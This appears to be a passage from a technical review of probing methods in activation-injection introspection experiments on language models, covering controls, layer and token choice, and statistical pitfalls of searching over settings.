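A threshold halfway between the means makes both kinds of error equally likely. An error occurs when $s$ is more than $d'/2$ standard deviations from its own mean, towards the other mean, so the balanced accuracy is $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

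Take an idealised case in which activations have $D = 4{,}096$ entries that vary independently around zero with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. A typical activation has length $\sigma\sqrt{4096} = 64\sigma$. A shift one twentieth as long has length $3.2\sigma$, so

$$d' = \frac{3.2\sigma}{\sigma} = 3.2, \qquad \Phi(1.6) \approx 94.5\%.$$

The natural variation is twenty times as long as the shift, but it spreads over 4,096 directions, and only the part along $v$ can hide the shift. If the researcher sets the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate instead, the detector still finds about 81% of the injections.

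A detector that uses only the norm does far worse. In units of $\sigma^2$, the squared length of a clean activation has mean 4,096 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2 \times 4096} \approx 90.5$. The shift adds $3.2^2 = 10.24$ to the mean, which gives $d' \approx 0.11$ and an accuracy of about 52%. The norm detector improves quickly with larger shifts because its separation grows with the square of the shift, while the linear detector's grows only in proportion to it. By the same approximation, the norm alone would reach about 94% accuracy once the shift was roughly 27% as long as typical variation. In this idealised case, the norm of the altered token would be enough to detect the injection at relative strengths of 1 to 8, which are common in these experiments.

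The covariance of the clean activations affects the probe's accuracy as much as the length of $v$ does. If clean activations vary ten times as much along $v$ as in the example, $d'$ falls to 0.32 and accuracy to 56%. If they vary a tenth as much, $d'$ rises to 32 and the probe makes almost no errors.

A linear probe can easily reach high accuracy even if the model itself has not detected the change. Rubin and colleagues injected vectors four times as long as a typical activation into a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions. If only a hundredth of that length reached the last token as a consistent shift, the idealised case would give $d' = 0.04 \times \sqrt{5120} \approx 2.9$, enough for a probe to tell injected from clean runs with about 92% accuracy.

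Two assumptions limit the result. First, the detector must know $v$ and $\Sigma$, whereas a real probe has to estimate them. A simple detector that takes the difference between the average injected and the average clean activation, from $n$ runs of each kind, has an accuracy of about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'^2/2}{\sqrt{d'^2 + 2D/n}}\right)$$

in the idealised case. With 144 runs of each kind, this is 73% instead of 94.5%, and it takes about 1,400 of each to reach 90%. A middling score may thus reflect a small training set.

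Second, the direction must be the same in every run. If each run uses a new random direction, the added vectors average to zero at the altered token, and no weighted sum can separate injected from clean activations there. But Rubin and colleagues' probe located random injections well from the last token, so the layers in between must turn the different vectors into a signal shared by all injections in a given sentence. That signal may be a loss of the sentence's original content. When layers rescale their inputs, a strong injection in almost any random direction shrinks that content, so later tokens may receive less of it. Rubin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

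### Decoding before and during training

Rubin and colleagues applied their probe to seven checkpoints from the first training stage of OLMo 3 32B and to the finished base model, using the same injection (layer 0, relative strength 4) and readout each time. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe's accuracy was 98.3%, close to its final 99.1%, while the model's answers were still at chance.

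The model's 11.1% answer accuracy at the early checkpoint does not show whether it was guessing or had not learned the task. A model that always gave the same digit would score exactly 11.1%, because each passage appears with the injection in each of the nine sentences. Rubin and colleagues also chose this setting after seeing the whole sweep, because the finished model answered most accurately there. An earlier checkpoint might answer better at another setting, and the gap between probe and answer accuracy depends heavily on the injection layer.

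Even on the network's initial random weights, before any training, the probe reached 37.2% accuracy, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. At half the strength, with a readout near the end of the network, the figures were 30.5% and 10.1%. Training the network clearly improves decoding, and does so early. At a relative strength of 1, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 76.9% over the first 8.4 billion tokens. The improvement was not steady, because at some strengths accuracy was higher at an early checkpoint than at the end of the first training stage.

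The prompt in this experiment includes a warning about an alteration and a question about where it is, and the question might help bring the signal to the last token. Rubin and colleagues removed both the warning and the question in a second experiment. The input was only the nine numbered sentences followed by neutral text, with random directions injected at layer 6. The probe read layer 24 at newline tokens placed right after the list and up to 256 tokens later. They ran this on three networks with OLMo's architecture and random Gaussian weights, and on the pretrained base model, with 180 test runs per seed.

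| Relative strength | Random weights, right after the list | Random weights, 256 tokens later | Pretrained, right after the list | Pretrained, 256 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5% | 10.9% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.5% | 24.3% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 16.9% | 13.5% | 50.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 19.1% | 53.0% | 14.8% |
| 8 | 31.5% | 21.5% | 48.1% | 14.3% |

In the random networks, a probe could still decode the location 256 tokens later at the two highest strengths. Accuracy for the first eight sentences alone was almost the same (30.6% and 21.9% at strength 8), so the result does not depend on the last sentence being close to the readout. Attention with random weights evidently passes on enough of the disturbance for a probe to decode its location. A model that learns to report the location during training therefore does not first have to learn to carry a trace of it forward,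 though training may make that trace much clearer.

However, the probes had learned something narrow. Rubin and colleagues froze probes from the random networks and applied them to new text. At strength 8, the probes scored 20.6% to 28.9% when the sentences were numbered. They fell to between 11.1% and 12.2%, which is chance, on the same text without the "SENTENCE 4:" labels. The probes may have depended on traces of the labels, which would fit the idea that they register missing content. But removing the labels also shortens the text and shifts every token's position, and those changes could also explain the drop. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that, on ordinary text, probes that screen for malicious requests can also lose most of their accuracy on new datasets.

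### What the controls rule out

In the pretrained columns of the table, the probe scored above chance at strength 0, and nobody has explained why. At this strength, the researchers assigned each run a target sentence but changed nothing, so the activations could contain no information about the label. The probe should have got 60 of 540 runs right (11.1%), but it got 77 (14.3%) at the near readout and 76 (14.1%) at the far one. Rubin and colleagues checked that the label was not among the features and that the injection code left the activations unchanged at this strength. A permutation test that refitted the probes gave p-values of 0.010 and 0.035 after adjustment for the two readouts.

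This may still be a coincidence. The two readouts come from the same runs, so they are not independent evidence, and an odd result could have turned up in many other cells of the experiment. The procedure may also be at fault. Rubin and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about how pretraining changes the spread of the signal. That is cautious, because an excess of three points cannot account for the fall from 53.0% to 14.8% between the near and far readouts. Differences of a few points in the pretrained model are unreliable until someone finds the cause.

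The strength-zero control exposed the problem. It repeats the whole experiment with the injection switched off to test whether the label has leaked into the data through the text, the order of the runs or the software. Numerical differences between runs could leak the label. With the default attention code, Rubin and colleagues could not always reproduce their stored activations exactly in a new process. If someone collected all clean runs in one process and all injected runs in another, a probe might learn to detect the process instead of the injection.

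Shuffling the labels tests the fitting and scoring. The researcher permutes the labels, refits the probe and checks that it scores at chance. In their comparison of training stages, Rubin and colleagues report one shuffled probe for each readout dataset. A single shuffle can reveal a gross error but not how much scores vary by chance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) repeated the shuffle 200 times for each of two models. Its probes distinguished altered from unaltered runs, with 144 activation vectors for training and 48 for testing. With the true labels, they scored 95.8% on Qwen2.5 7B and 75.0% on Mistral 7B, while the models' own reports stayed at chance.

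None of the 200 shuffled probes matched the real one in either model, but their scores had a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points, and the top 5% reached 62.5% or more. Most of that spread comes from the small test set, since the share of heads in 48 fair coin tosses has a standard deviation of 7.2 points. At this sample size, 62% accuracy from a real probe would therefore be no evidence of a signal. Ferrara also reports a mistake in the software's original criterion, which required every shuffled score to stay within ten points of chance. Running more shuffles makes it more likely that one will fall outside that range. The right test compares the real score with a high percentile of the shuffled scores.

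A shuffled-label control must also preserve the structure of the data. If all runs of a passage share a label, shuffling the labels of individual runs destroys a regularity that the real probe could have used. For probes that track a state through a sequence, *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a stricter control that shuffles whole series of labels between sequences, so that each sequence gets a plausible series of labels but the wrong one.

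Neither control shows that *training* produced the information. To test that, researchers run the same probe on an untrained network. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes on a network that designs molecules predicted the molecules' drug-likeness with a score of 0.586, compared with 0.581 for the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases and proposes formally testing every result against a randomised network. It also recommends intermediate comparisons, such as partly trained checkpoints, which Rubin and colleagues' training series in effect provides.

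When a probe succeeds on a random network in an injection experiment, it has detected a real change, because the researcher altered the activations. The dead salmon result, by contrast, was a false positive. Success on a random network does mean that a good probe score isn't evidence of a learned ability to monitor activations. The probe scores 37.2% on the untrained OLMo network and 99.1% on the trained one. Training accounts for the difference, but the model did not necessarily learn anything like introspection.

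The norm-only baseline tests a cruder explanation, that the probe detects only the length of each activation. The researcher fits a second probe that receives only this length. If it does as well as the full probe, there is no reason to say that the full probe decodes anything more specific. Rubin and colleagues' random-network probes passed this test, but at tokens that had received no injection. The calculation above suggests that at the altered token itself, the norm-only probe will often be perfectly accurate.

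### Control tasks and selectivity

The controls above became common partly because of a dispute over linguistic probes. Researchers had found that probes could read parts of speech and grammatical structure from language models with very high accuracy, but it was unclear whether the models had encoded the grammar or the probes had learned it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself.

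"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tests probes for part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word one of 45 tags, on ELMo, a recurrent language model that predates most transformers. In its control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in all contexts. "Cat" might always be tag 17 and "runs" always tag 3. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

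| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the meaningless one. This is a strong reason to prefer linear probes, although even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Dropout, the usual way to restrain probes at the time, did not reliably increase selectivity. Smaller hidden layers, stronger weight penalties and fewer training examples could increase it, though not for every task.

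Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of the word. The second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than a baseline with an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word embeddings (96.3%), but the baseline's selectivity was much lower, at 20.6.

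Belinkov points out that the control task suits properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply it to whole sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the task's assumption that random tags cannot be present in the representation. If a representation identifies each word, the random tags are easy to learn, so high control accuracy may not come from the probe itself. The paper's own method, which probes a model through a prompt, scored 74.48% on the control task. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

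Belinkov's review also covers two alternatives. Pimentel and colleagues compare the information in a representation before and after applying a function that removes some of that information, but later work found this nearly equivalent to control tasks. Voita and Titov measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure counts the probe's complexity as well as its errors, so it would distinguish a simple rule from a complicated one with the same accuracy.

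Recent work designs controls for the specific shortcuts a probe could use in a dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Success depends partly on the state's position in the chain, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which the probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Selectivity against the second control was positive for all 50 probes at the layers of the main analysis, with means of 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models, so these probes had learned more than position. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tries to detect benchmark questions in a model's training data, adds a classifier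 that uses only surface differences between the two sets of texts.

An injection experiment can often achieve the same through its design. If injected and clean runs use identical text, a classifier given only the text cannot tell them apart. If the researcher gave each passage a random label and kept whole passages out of training, no probe could do better than chance on that control, because it would not have been trained on the test passages' labels. A control task is still useful when something recurs across training and test data, as the sentences and concepts would in Rubin and colleagues' main comparison.

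### Decodable does not mean used

A probe that passes all these checks can still rely on directions in the activations that later layers ignore. Belinkov reviews work in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' activations.

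*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds that a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B relies on some features that the model uses and many that it doesn't. It splits the probe into features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. It then ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they influence the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features.

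*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small networks trained on nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth, the most recent unclosed bracket, and the distance between brackets. Removing the probe's directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking attention to the unclosed bracket ruined it. The two results are not fully comparable, because blocking attention is a different operation from removing a direction.

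A model can also fail to use information that is present in its activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model chose the wrong value among many competing ones, a probe on the last layer recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. OLMo was in a similar position after 8.4 billion tokens.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, the researcher has to change that information and observe the model's answer. Elazar and colleagues, also in Belinkov's review, fitted a probe, removed the directions it relied on and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. Repetition is needed because a new probe can often find the same information after one direction is removed. High probe accuracy for a property did not imply that removing it would greatly reduce the language model's performance. Giulianelli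 and colleagues got a more favourable result when they used a probe to adjust a model's representation of grammatical number, and the model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. So probes sometimes find information the model uses, but their accuracy does not show when they have. Rubin and colleagues did not run the corresponding experiment for injections, which would remove the nine-way probe's directions at the last token and check whether the model still names the right sentence.

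### When a probe fails

A linear probe can have low accuracy even when the activations contain the information, because a linear probe on one token detects only a consistent shift in that token's activation. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from its activations during the reasoning. The best linear probe reached 31.85%, only slightly above the 28.24% of a control probe with random labels. A probe that used attention to combine many tokens reached 87.98%, so the activations did contain information about the answer that a single weighted sum at each token could not recover.

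The Gaussian model gives a simpler case, in which the researcher adds $+\alpha v$ in half of the injected runs and $-\alpha v$ in the other half. The mean activation is then the same with and without an injection, so a linear probe does no better than chance at any strength. A detector that uses the absolute value of $s$ would find large injections of either sign. Anyone who gets a null result when the injection direction varies between runs should therefore try at least one nonlinear detector, such as the norm, before concluding that the injection didn't change the activations.

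A probe can also miss a signal if it has too little training data or was fitted on different text. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the location may still have been present in the activations when the frozen probes fell to chance on text without sentence numbers. Fitting a new probe on the unnumbered text would have tested this directly.

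## Choosing the layer and the token

A probe that fails at one layer or token may succeed at another, and a model's ability to locate an injection may also depend heavily on the injection's depth. Each experiment of this kind involves three choices: the injection layer, where the researcher adds the vector; the readout layer, where a probe reads the activations; and the readout token, the position in the text at which the probe reads them. In one comparison, Rubin and colleagues added vectors at layer 6 to the tokens of one sentence and read layer 24 at the last token of the prompt.

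The readout has to be at a deeper layer than the injection, and at the same token or a later one, or there is no change to detect. A researcher can put a probe anywhere within these limits, but the model's answer always comes from the last layer at the last token. Layer numbers start at 0, and the vector goes into a layer's output, so even an injection at layer 0 comes after one layer has processed the text.

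### Early injections in Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami and colleagues measured how localisation depends on the injection layer. They drew ten short sentences from a list of 100 and injected a concept vector into each in turn. They prefilled the assistant's reply with a statement that the model had detected an injected thought, so it only had to supply the sentence number. They tried ten concepts, seven coefficients from 2 to 20 and eleven layers from 0 to 20.

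Accuracy peaked at 88% at layer 2 with a coefficient of 5. It fell to 76% at layer 3 with the same coefficient, and to 65% at layer 4 with a coefficient of 8. From layer 11 onwards, it was at or below chance. Some concepts did better than these averages. For example, the vector for "Origami" gave 100% accuracy at layer 0 with a coefficient of only 2.

In a second task, the model read two sentences that both contained an injection and had to say which was stronger. The researchers then swapped the two strengths and asked again, so a preference for "1" or "2" could not raise accuracy. At layer 3, with coefficients of 3 and 7, accuracy was 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 73% with coefficients of 2 and 6, and averaged 47% over layers 15 to 30.

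Hahami and colleagues counted a trial as correct if the injections moved the difference between the logits for "1" and "2" in the right direction, compared with a clean run. The 83% is therefore not the share of trials in which the model gave the right answer, and a model that answered "1" both times could get full marks. They also read the results as graded sensitivity, because accuracy was higher when the injections differed more in strength. The size of the difference can't explain the whole pattern, though, because 3 against 7 and 2 against 6 differ by the same amount and their scores are ten points apart.

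### Why later injections fail

Hahami and colleagues explain the fall with depth by arguing that a late injection leaves too few layers to process the change, which also fades before it can affect the answer. Attention heads pick up the change and carry it to the final token, and another 10 to 15 layers turn it into an answer. Meanwhile, the residual stream returns towards its normal state.

In the first of three analyses supporting this account, they injected a vector at layer 2 into one of five sentences and measured how each of the model's 1,024 attention heads changed its attention from the final token to each sentence. They counted a head as correct if its attention increased most for the altered sentence, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. All 32 heads in layer 3 were correct every time. Accuracy was between 67% and 97% in layers 4 to 8 and averaged 37% in layers 20 to 31.

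The next analysis used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer. The result is roughly the answer the model would give if it stopped there. After an injection at layer 2, the accuracy of this early answer was 28% at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, where it levelled off.

Finally, they compared the injected and clean residual streams layer by layer. The cosine similarity between them returned towards 1, and the component of their difference along the injected vector shrank exponentially.

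The attention and logit-lens results come from a successful injection at layer 2. To show why late injections fail, the researchers would need to repeat the measurements with injections at layer 11 or 20. The heads in layer 3 may track the change so well only because they come immediately after the injection. If so, the heads in layer 12 would do the same for an injection at layer 11.

The number of remaining layers does not explain the fall either. After an injection at layer 2, the early answer took 18 layers to level off. An injection at layer 11 has 20 layers left, yet accuracy there is at chance. A better explanation is that the task depends on particular layers and an injection has to arrive before them. Zou and colleagues found something similar in the same model, where the location of an injection at layer 0 became clearly visible at the final token only at layer 17. But injections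 at layers 11 and 14 would still arrive before layer 17, so they should work too unless earlier layers have to prepare the signal first.

Fading is an even weaker explanation by itself. A signal that shrinks at every layer shrinks most when it has many layers to cross, so early injections should suffer more than late ones. The rise in cosine also needs no active correction. Suppose that the injected vector is twice as long as the original activation and at right angles to it, which gives a cosine of 0.45. If the later layers add exactly what they would have added in a clean run, and the clean stream grows fourfold, the cosine rises to

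$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{4^2+2^2}} \approx 0.89,$$

although nothing has removed the injected vector. The shrinking component along the vector is better evidence, because the stream only loses it if later layers write against it. Even so, the information may have moved into other directions.

The rival explanation is that the residual stream grows with depth, so a fixed coefficient becomes smaller relative to it. Some of the numbers fit this explanation, since the result at layer 4 used a coefficient of 8, while those at layers 2 and 3 used 5. The strength comparison used no coefficient above 8, so relative size could explain more of the fall there than in localisation.

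Zou and colleagues avoided this confound by using relative strengths in their sweep. With 1,000 trials per setting, the best layer was still layer 0 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and layer 3 in Qwen3 4B. The shrinking relative size of a fixed coefficient therefore does not explain the preference for early layers, though it may make Hahami and colleagues' curve steeper. The best layer alone does not show how steeply accuracy falls after it.

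The results for OLMo 3 32B count against both explanations. At the same relative strength of 4, the finished base model's accuracy in Rubin and colleagues' test was 89.6% with injections at layer 0 but only 37.7% at layer 6, even though 57 layers remained after layer 6, more than Llama has in total. The layer 24 probe's accuracy fell much less, from 99.1% to 83.1%. The signal therefore did reach the last token, though it could have faded between layer 24 and the output.

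Researchers usually compute a concept vector at the layer where they will inject it, so moving the injection also changes the vector. Random directions do not depend on the layer, so a change in the vectors does not explain why OLMo's accuracy on them fell from at least 79% at layer 0 to 32.6% at layer 6.

The timing of the injection may matter because earlier layers have already used the original word. At layer 0, a strong injection overwhelms the word before almost any other layer has used it. By layer 6, attention has had six more layers to copy the word's clean content to later tokens, so the altered sentence may look less unusual from the end of the prompt. Nobody has tested this, but a researcher could do so by preventing later text from attending to any of the nine sentences until after the injection, and checking whether accuracy at layer 6 recovers.

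Early injections also have larger effects on unrelated answers, as expected if this guess is right. When Hahami and colleagues asked Llama factual questions whose answer was "no", injections at layer 0 raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 1.66 on average. At layer 4 the rise was 0.50, and from layer 8 onwards the injections slightly lowered it. The injection coefficients were fixed, so the injection's size relative to the activations probably contributes here too.

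*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to locate an injection and name its concept. Training with injections at random layers consistently gave better results than training with injections at a fixed layer. A researcher who trains a detector should therefore vary the injection layer, unless the detector will only be used on injections at one layer.

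### Why naming a concept favours deeper injections

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that injection worked best much deeper in Gemma 3 27B, at layer 37 of 62. They used a different task, in which they told the model that half the trials would contain an injected thought, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Another language model judged the free-form answers.

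With 500 concepts, the model detected injections most often when they were made in the middle layers. To measure naming separately, the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, and let it fill in the concept. The model named the concept correctly more often as the injection moved towards the late layers. Layer 37 gave the highest rate of trials in which the model both reported an injection and named the right concept.

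A combined score of this kind will usually favour a deeper layer than detection alone. Let $D(L)$ be the share of injections at layer $L$ that the model detects, and $N(L)$ the share of those for which it also names the concept. The combined rate is $R(L) = D(L)\,N(L)$, and its slope is

$$R' = D'N + DN'.$$

At the layer where detection peaks, $D' = 0$. If naming is still improving there, $N' > 0$ and therefore $R' > 0$, so the combined rate peaks at a later layer. Naming improves with depth partly because a vector at a late layer passes through few layers before the output matrix and can raise the logit of its own word almost directly.

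In the sentence task, attention must carry the signal from one marked sentence to the end of the prompt, along with that sentence's number. The signal also had less far to travel in Macar and colleagues' experiment, where the model did not have to give a location. At the last token of their prompt, the internal features that responded to the injection were most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection. The MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect on detection whether the injection was at layer 29 or layer 37, which suggests that an injection only has to arrive before layer 45.

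| Experiment | Model and number of layers | How the vector's length was set | Task | Best injection layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | Fixed coefficient | Ten sentences | 2 |
| Hahami and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | Fixed coefficient | Stronger of two injections | 3 |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, 36 | Relative to the altered token | Ten tokens or "none" | 3 |
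| Zou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | Relative to the altered token | Ten tokens or "none" | 0 |
| Zou and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B, 48 | Relative to the altered token | Ten tokens or "none" | 0 |
| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B, 64 | Relative to the layer's median norm | Nine sentences | 0 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, 62 | Multiple of the vector's own length | Detect and name | 37 |

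The two Gemma models differ in size, and the experiments set the vector's length differently, so the table does not isolate the effect of the task. But a good injection layer for localisation is a poor default for naming, and the reverse is probably true too.

### The readout layer

A readout soon after the injection can fail because attention has not yet carried the signal to the readout token. Zou and colleagues examined this at the final token of the prompt with K-means, which groups vectors without using labels. They made ten groups, used training trials to match each group to an injection position, and scored the match on validation trials. In each model, accuracy rose sharply within a single layer, which was layer 24 in Qwen, 17 in Llama and 29 in Gemma. The injections were at layers 3, 0 and 0, so the rise came 21, 17 and 29 layers after the injection.

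K-means finds only large differences, and its accuracy was already above chance one layer before the jump. A trained linear probe would probably find the location earlier. The jump therefore shows where location starts to dominate the differences between runs, not where the information first appears.

The last layer may not be the best place to find the signal, even though it seems the natural one to compare with the model's answer. In Llama, the ten groups had partly mixed again by the last layer. Macar and colleagues cite work by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which a logit lens could detect an injection in the middle layers of a Qwen model, although the model's answers usually denied it.

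The best readout can also change during training. Rubin and colleagues used layer 24 throughout their comparison of training stages. When they used the data to select the readout for OLMo's untrained weights, at a relative strength of 2, the selected layer was 60 every time, possibly because an untrained network has no heads that specialise in carrying location, so the trace builds up a little at each layer. Using a readout chosen for the trained model may therefore understate what a probe could decode from the untrained one.

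A probe that works well on familiar data may work less well on new data. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* with probes on a vision transformer, a network that treats patches of an image as tokens. When the images differed strongly from the training images, probes on the final layers lost more accuracy than probes on the intermediate layers. After the researchers fine-tuned the network on the new images, probes on the final layers were again the most accurate.

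The choice of component within a layer also mattered. On sketches, the best probe on the activations inside the MLP scored 34.9%, compared with 33.0% for the best probe on the output of a whole layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the layer-output probe did better, scoring 92.1% compared with 85.3% for the MLP probe. Because these probes classified images rather than detecting injections, the results only justify checking several readouts on new text. They don't show that a middle layer will be best in a language model.

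### The readout token

A probe at the injected token may detect only the added vector, but it is still a useful check on the code. If the probe cannot detect a strong injection with a fixed direction there, the code is probably using the wrong token or layer.

The token immediately after the injection is the first one that attention can carry the change to. The injection can affect this token's activation only through earlier tokens, so a successful probe there shows that the signal has spread. In Zou and colleagues' task, the heads that help to select the reported position increase their attention to this token but not to the injected one. However, the probe's task is easier than the model's, because the probe only has to detect whether the previous token changed.

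At the final prompt token, the location must be present in a form that distinguishes all the candidates. The model also computes the first token of its answer there, so this is the fairest place to compare a probe with the model. In Rubin and colleagues' main test, the final token is the space after the word "SENTENCE", just before the digit. The question comes earlier in the prompt and may have caused the model to gather the location.

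Probing neutral tokens after the list tests whether the signal spreads even when no question follows. In their experiment without a question, Rubin and colleagues put the same newline token at every readout, so differences between tokens could not help the probe. With random weights and a relative strength of 8, probe accuracy had barely fallen after 16 tokens (from 31.5% to 29.8%), but after 64 it was 23.5%, close to its level after 256.

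In the pretrained model, the probe right after the list scored 53.0% at a relative strength of 4. With the same strength, injection layer and readout layer, the probe at the final token of the prompted test scored 80.2% on random directions. The question may have raised the score, but the prompted test also reused sentences between training and test data, while the other experiment did not. A fair comparison would keep the sentence pools fixed and add or remove only the question.

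| Readout token | What success shows | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Injected token | The activation changed | The probe finds only the added vector |
| Next token | Attention has carried the change forward | The probe does not need to distinguish positions |
| Final prompt token | The location is available where the answer starts | The prompt may have helped to gather it |
| Later neutral token | The change spreads without a question | A weak signal may look like none |

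A researcher can also average the activations over several tokens before fitting the probe, which is called pooling. Whether this helps depends on how many of the tokens carry the signal. Suppose that $k$ of $m$ tokens contain the same shift, that a probe on one of these tokens has a separation of $d'$ standard deviations, and that the noise at any two tokens has correlation $\rho$. The separation after averaging is

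$$d'_{\text{pool}} = d'\,\frac{k}{\sqrt{m\,(1+(m-1)\rho)}}.$$

In the earlier example, $d'$ was 3.2 and accuracy was 94.5%. If ten tokens all carry the shift and their noise is independent, averaging over them raises $d'$ to about 10, and errors almost disappear. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between tokens, as it might within one sentence, $d'$ rises only to 4.3. If only one of the ten tokens carries the shift and the noise is independent, averaging lowers $d'$ to 1.0 and accuracy to 69%.

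Averaging over the whole prompt also removes the location. At the injection layer, adding the same vector to a five-word sentence changes the average by the same amount whether the sentence is at the start or end of the prompt. A probe trained on this average can detect an injection but cannot locate it, except through traces that later layers leave. Averaging each sentence separately keeps the location and still reduces noise. A probe that learns which tokens to weight can do better than a plain average, but it has more parameters to fit and more ways to learn something irrelevant.

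### The cost of searching

With several injection layers, strengths, readout layers and tokens, a sweep soon covers dozens of settings. If the researcher reports the best one, part of its score is luck. Suppose that 70 settings all have a true accuracy of 11.1%, one in nine, and that each has 90 independent trials. The expected number of correct answers in one setting is 10, with a standard deviation of

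$$\sqrt{90 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \times \tfrac{8}{9}} \approx 2.98.$$

The best of 70 normally distributed scores lies about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting should have about 17 correct answers, or 19%, by chance. The exact binomial calculation gives a median of 17 and a mean of 17.6. A setting with 17 correct answers would look significant if it were the only one tested, because the probability of getting at least 17 by chance is 2%. Keeping the risk of any false positive among the 70 settings below 5% requires a threshold of 22 correct answers, or 24.4%.

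In real sweeps, luck can raise the best score by less or more than in this example. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so 70 settings may amount to far fewer independent attempts. Repeated runs of the same text are also related, which usually makes each score less precise than the number of trials suggests. If each text receives the injection in every position, answers that don't depend on the injection always score exactly one in nine, however many settings are searched. In that design, luck affects the score only when the injections change the answers haphazardly.

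Larger samples reduce the problem quickly. Hahami and colleagues tested 77 combinations of layer and coefficient, with at least 500 predictions for each. By the same approximation, luck alone would raise the best combination from 10% to about 13%, so it cannot explain 88%. Luck can still affect smaller differences, such as those between neighbouring layers.

Searching for the best setting also distorts comparisons when one side has more settings to try. For each OLMo 3 32B checkpoint, Rubin and colleagues tested the model's answers at five injection layers and five strengths, or 25 settings. The probe could also use any of 4 to 16 readout layers, depending on the injection layer, which gave it 275 settings in total. Picking the best score on each side would favour the probe even if both were equally good.

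The remedy is to choose the setting on one part of the data and score it on another. Rubin and colleagues had three seeds, each with its own passages and vectors. They picked the best setting on two seeds, measured its accuracy on the third, and repeated this so that each seed was the test once. If a setting scored best only by luck, its expected accuracy on the remaining seed would fall back to 11.1%. For the finished model's answers, they selected an injection at layer 0 with a relative strength of 4 in all three rounds, so the 89.6% is not the result of picking a lucky setting from the sweep. However, this was the highest strength they tried in that experiment, and a stronger injection might have done better.

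New seeds protect only against luck in whatever differs between them, and these three shared the same model weights, sentence pool and concepts. Their test scores are also not independent, because each seed helps to choose the setting for the other two. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn against reading the spread of the scores as the uncertainty from three separate experiments. Zou and colleagues kept the text more separate by using different candidate tokens for calibration and testing.

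*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports the peak accuracy of six untrained models, each at its own best layer and strength, and finds that accuracy generally increases with size. Choosing the setting for each model separately is reasonable, because the same layer number means different things in networks of different depth. But larger models often have more layers to search, which can raise their peak scores by chance, so the scores should come from data that wasn't used to choose the setting.

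Fixing the settings in advance avoids most of the search. For their random networks, Rubin and colleagues specified eight tests per seed beforehand, combining two strengths, two distances and two readout layers. They compared each probe with 199 probes trained on shuffled labels and corrected the p-values for the eight tests. Every result passed. With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 200, or 0.005, which just meets the strictest threshold for eight tests (0.05/8, or 0.00625). A sweep of 70 settings would need about 1,400 shuffles per setting before any result could pass.

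## Finding the components that carry the signal

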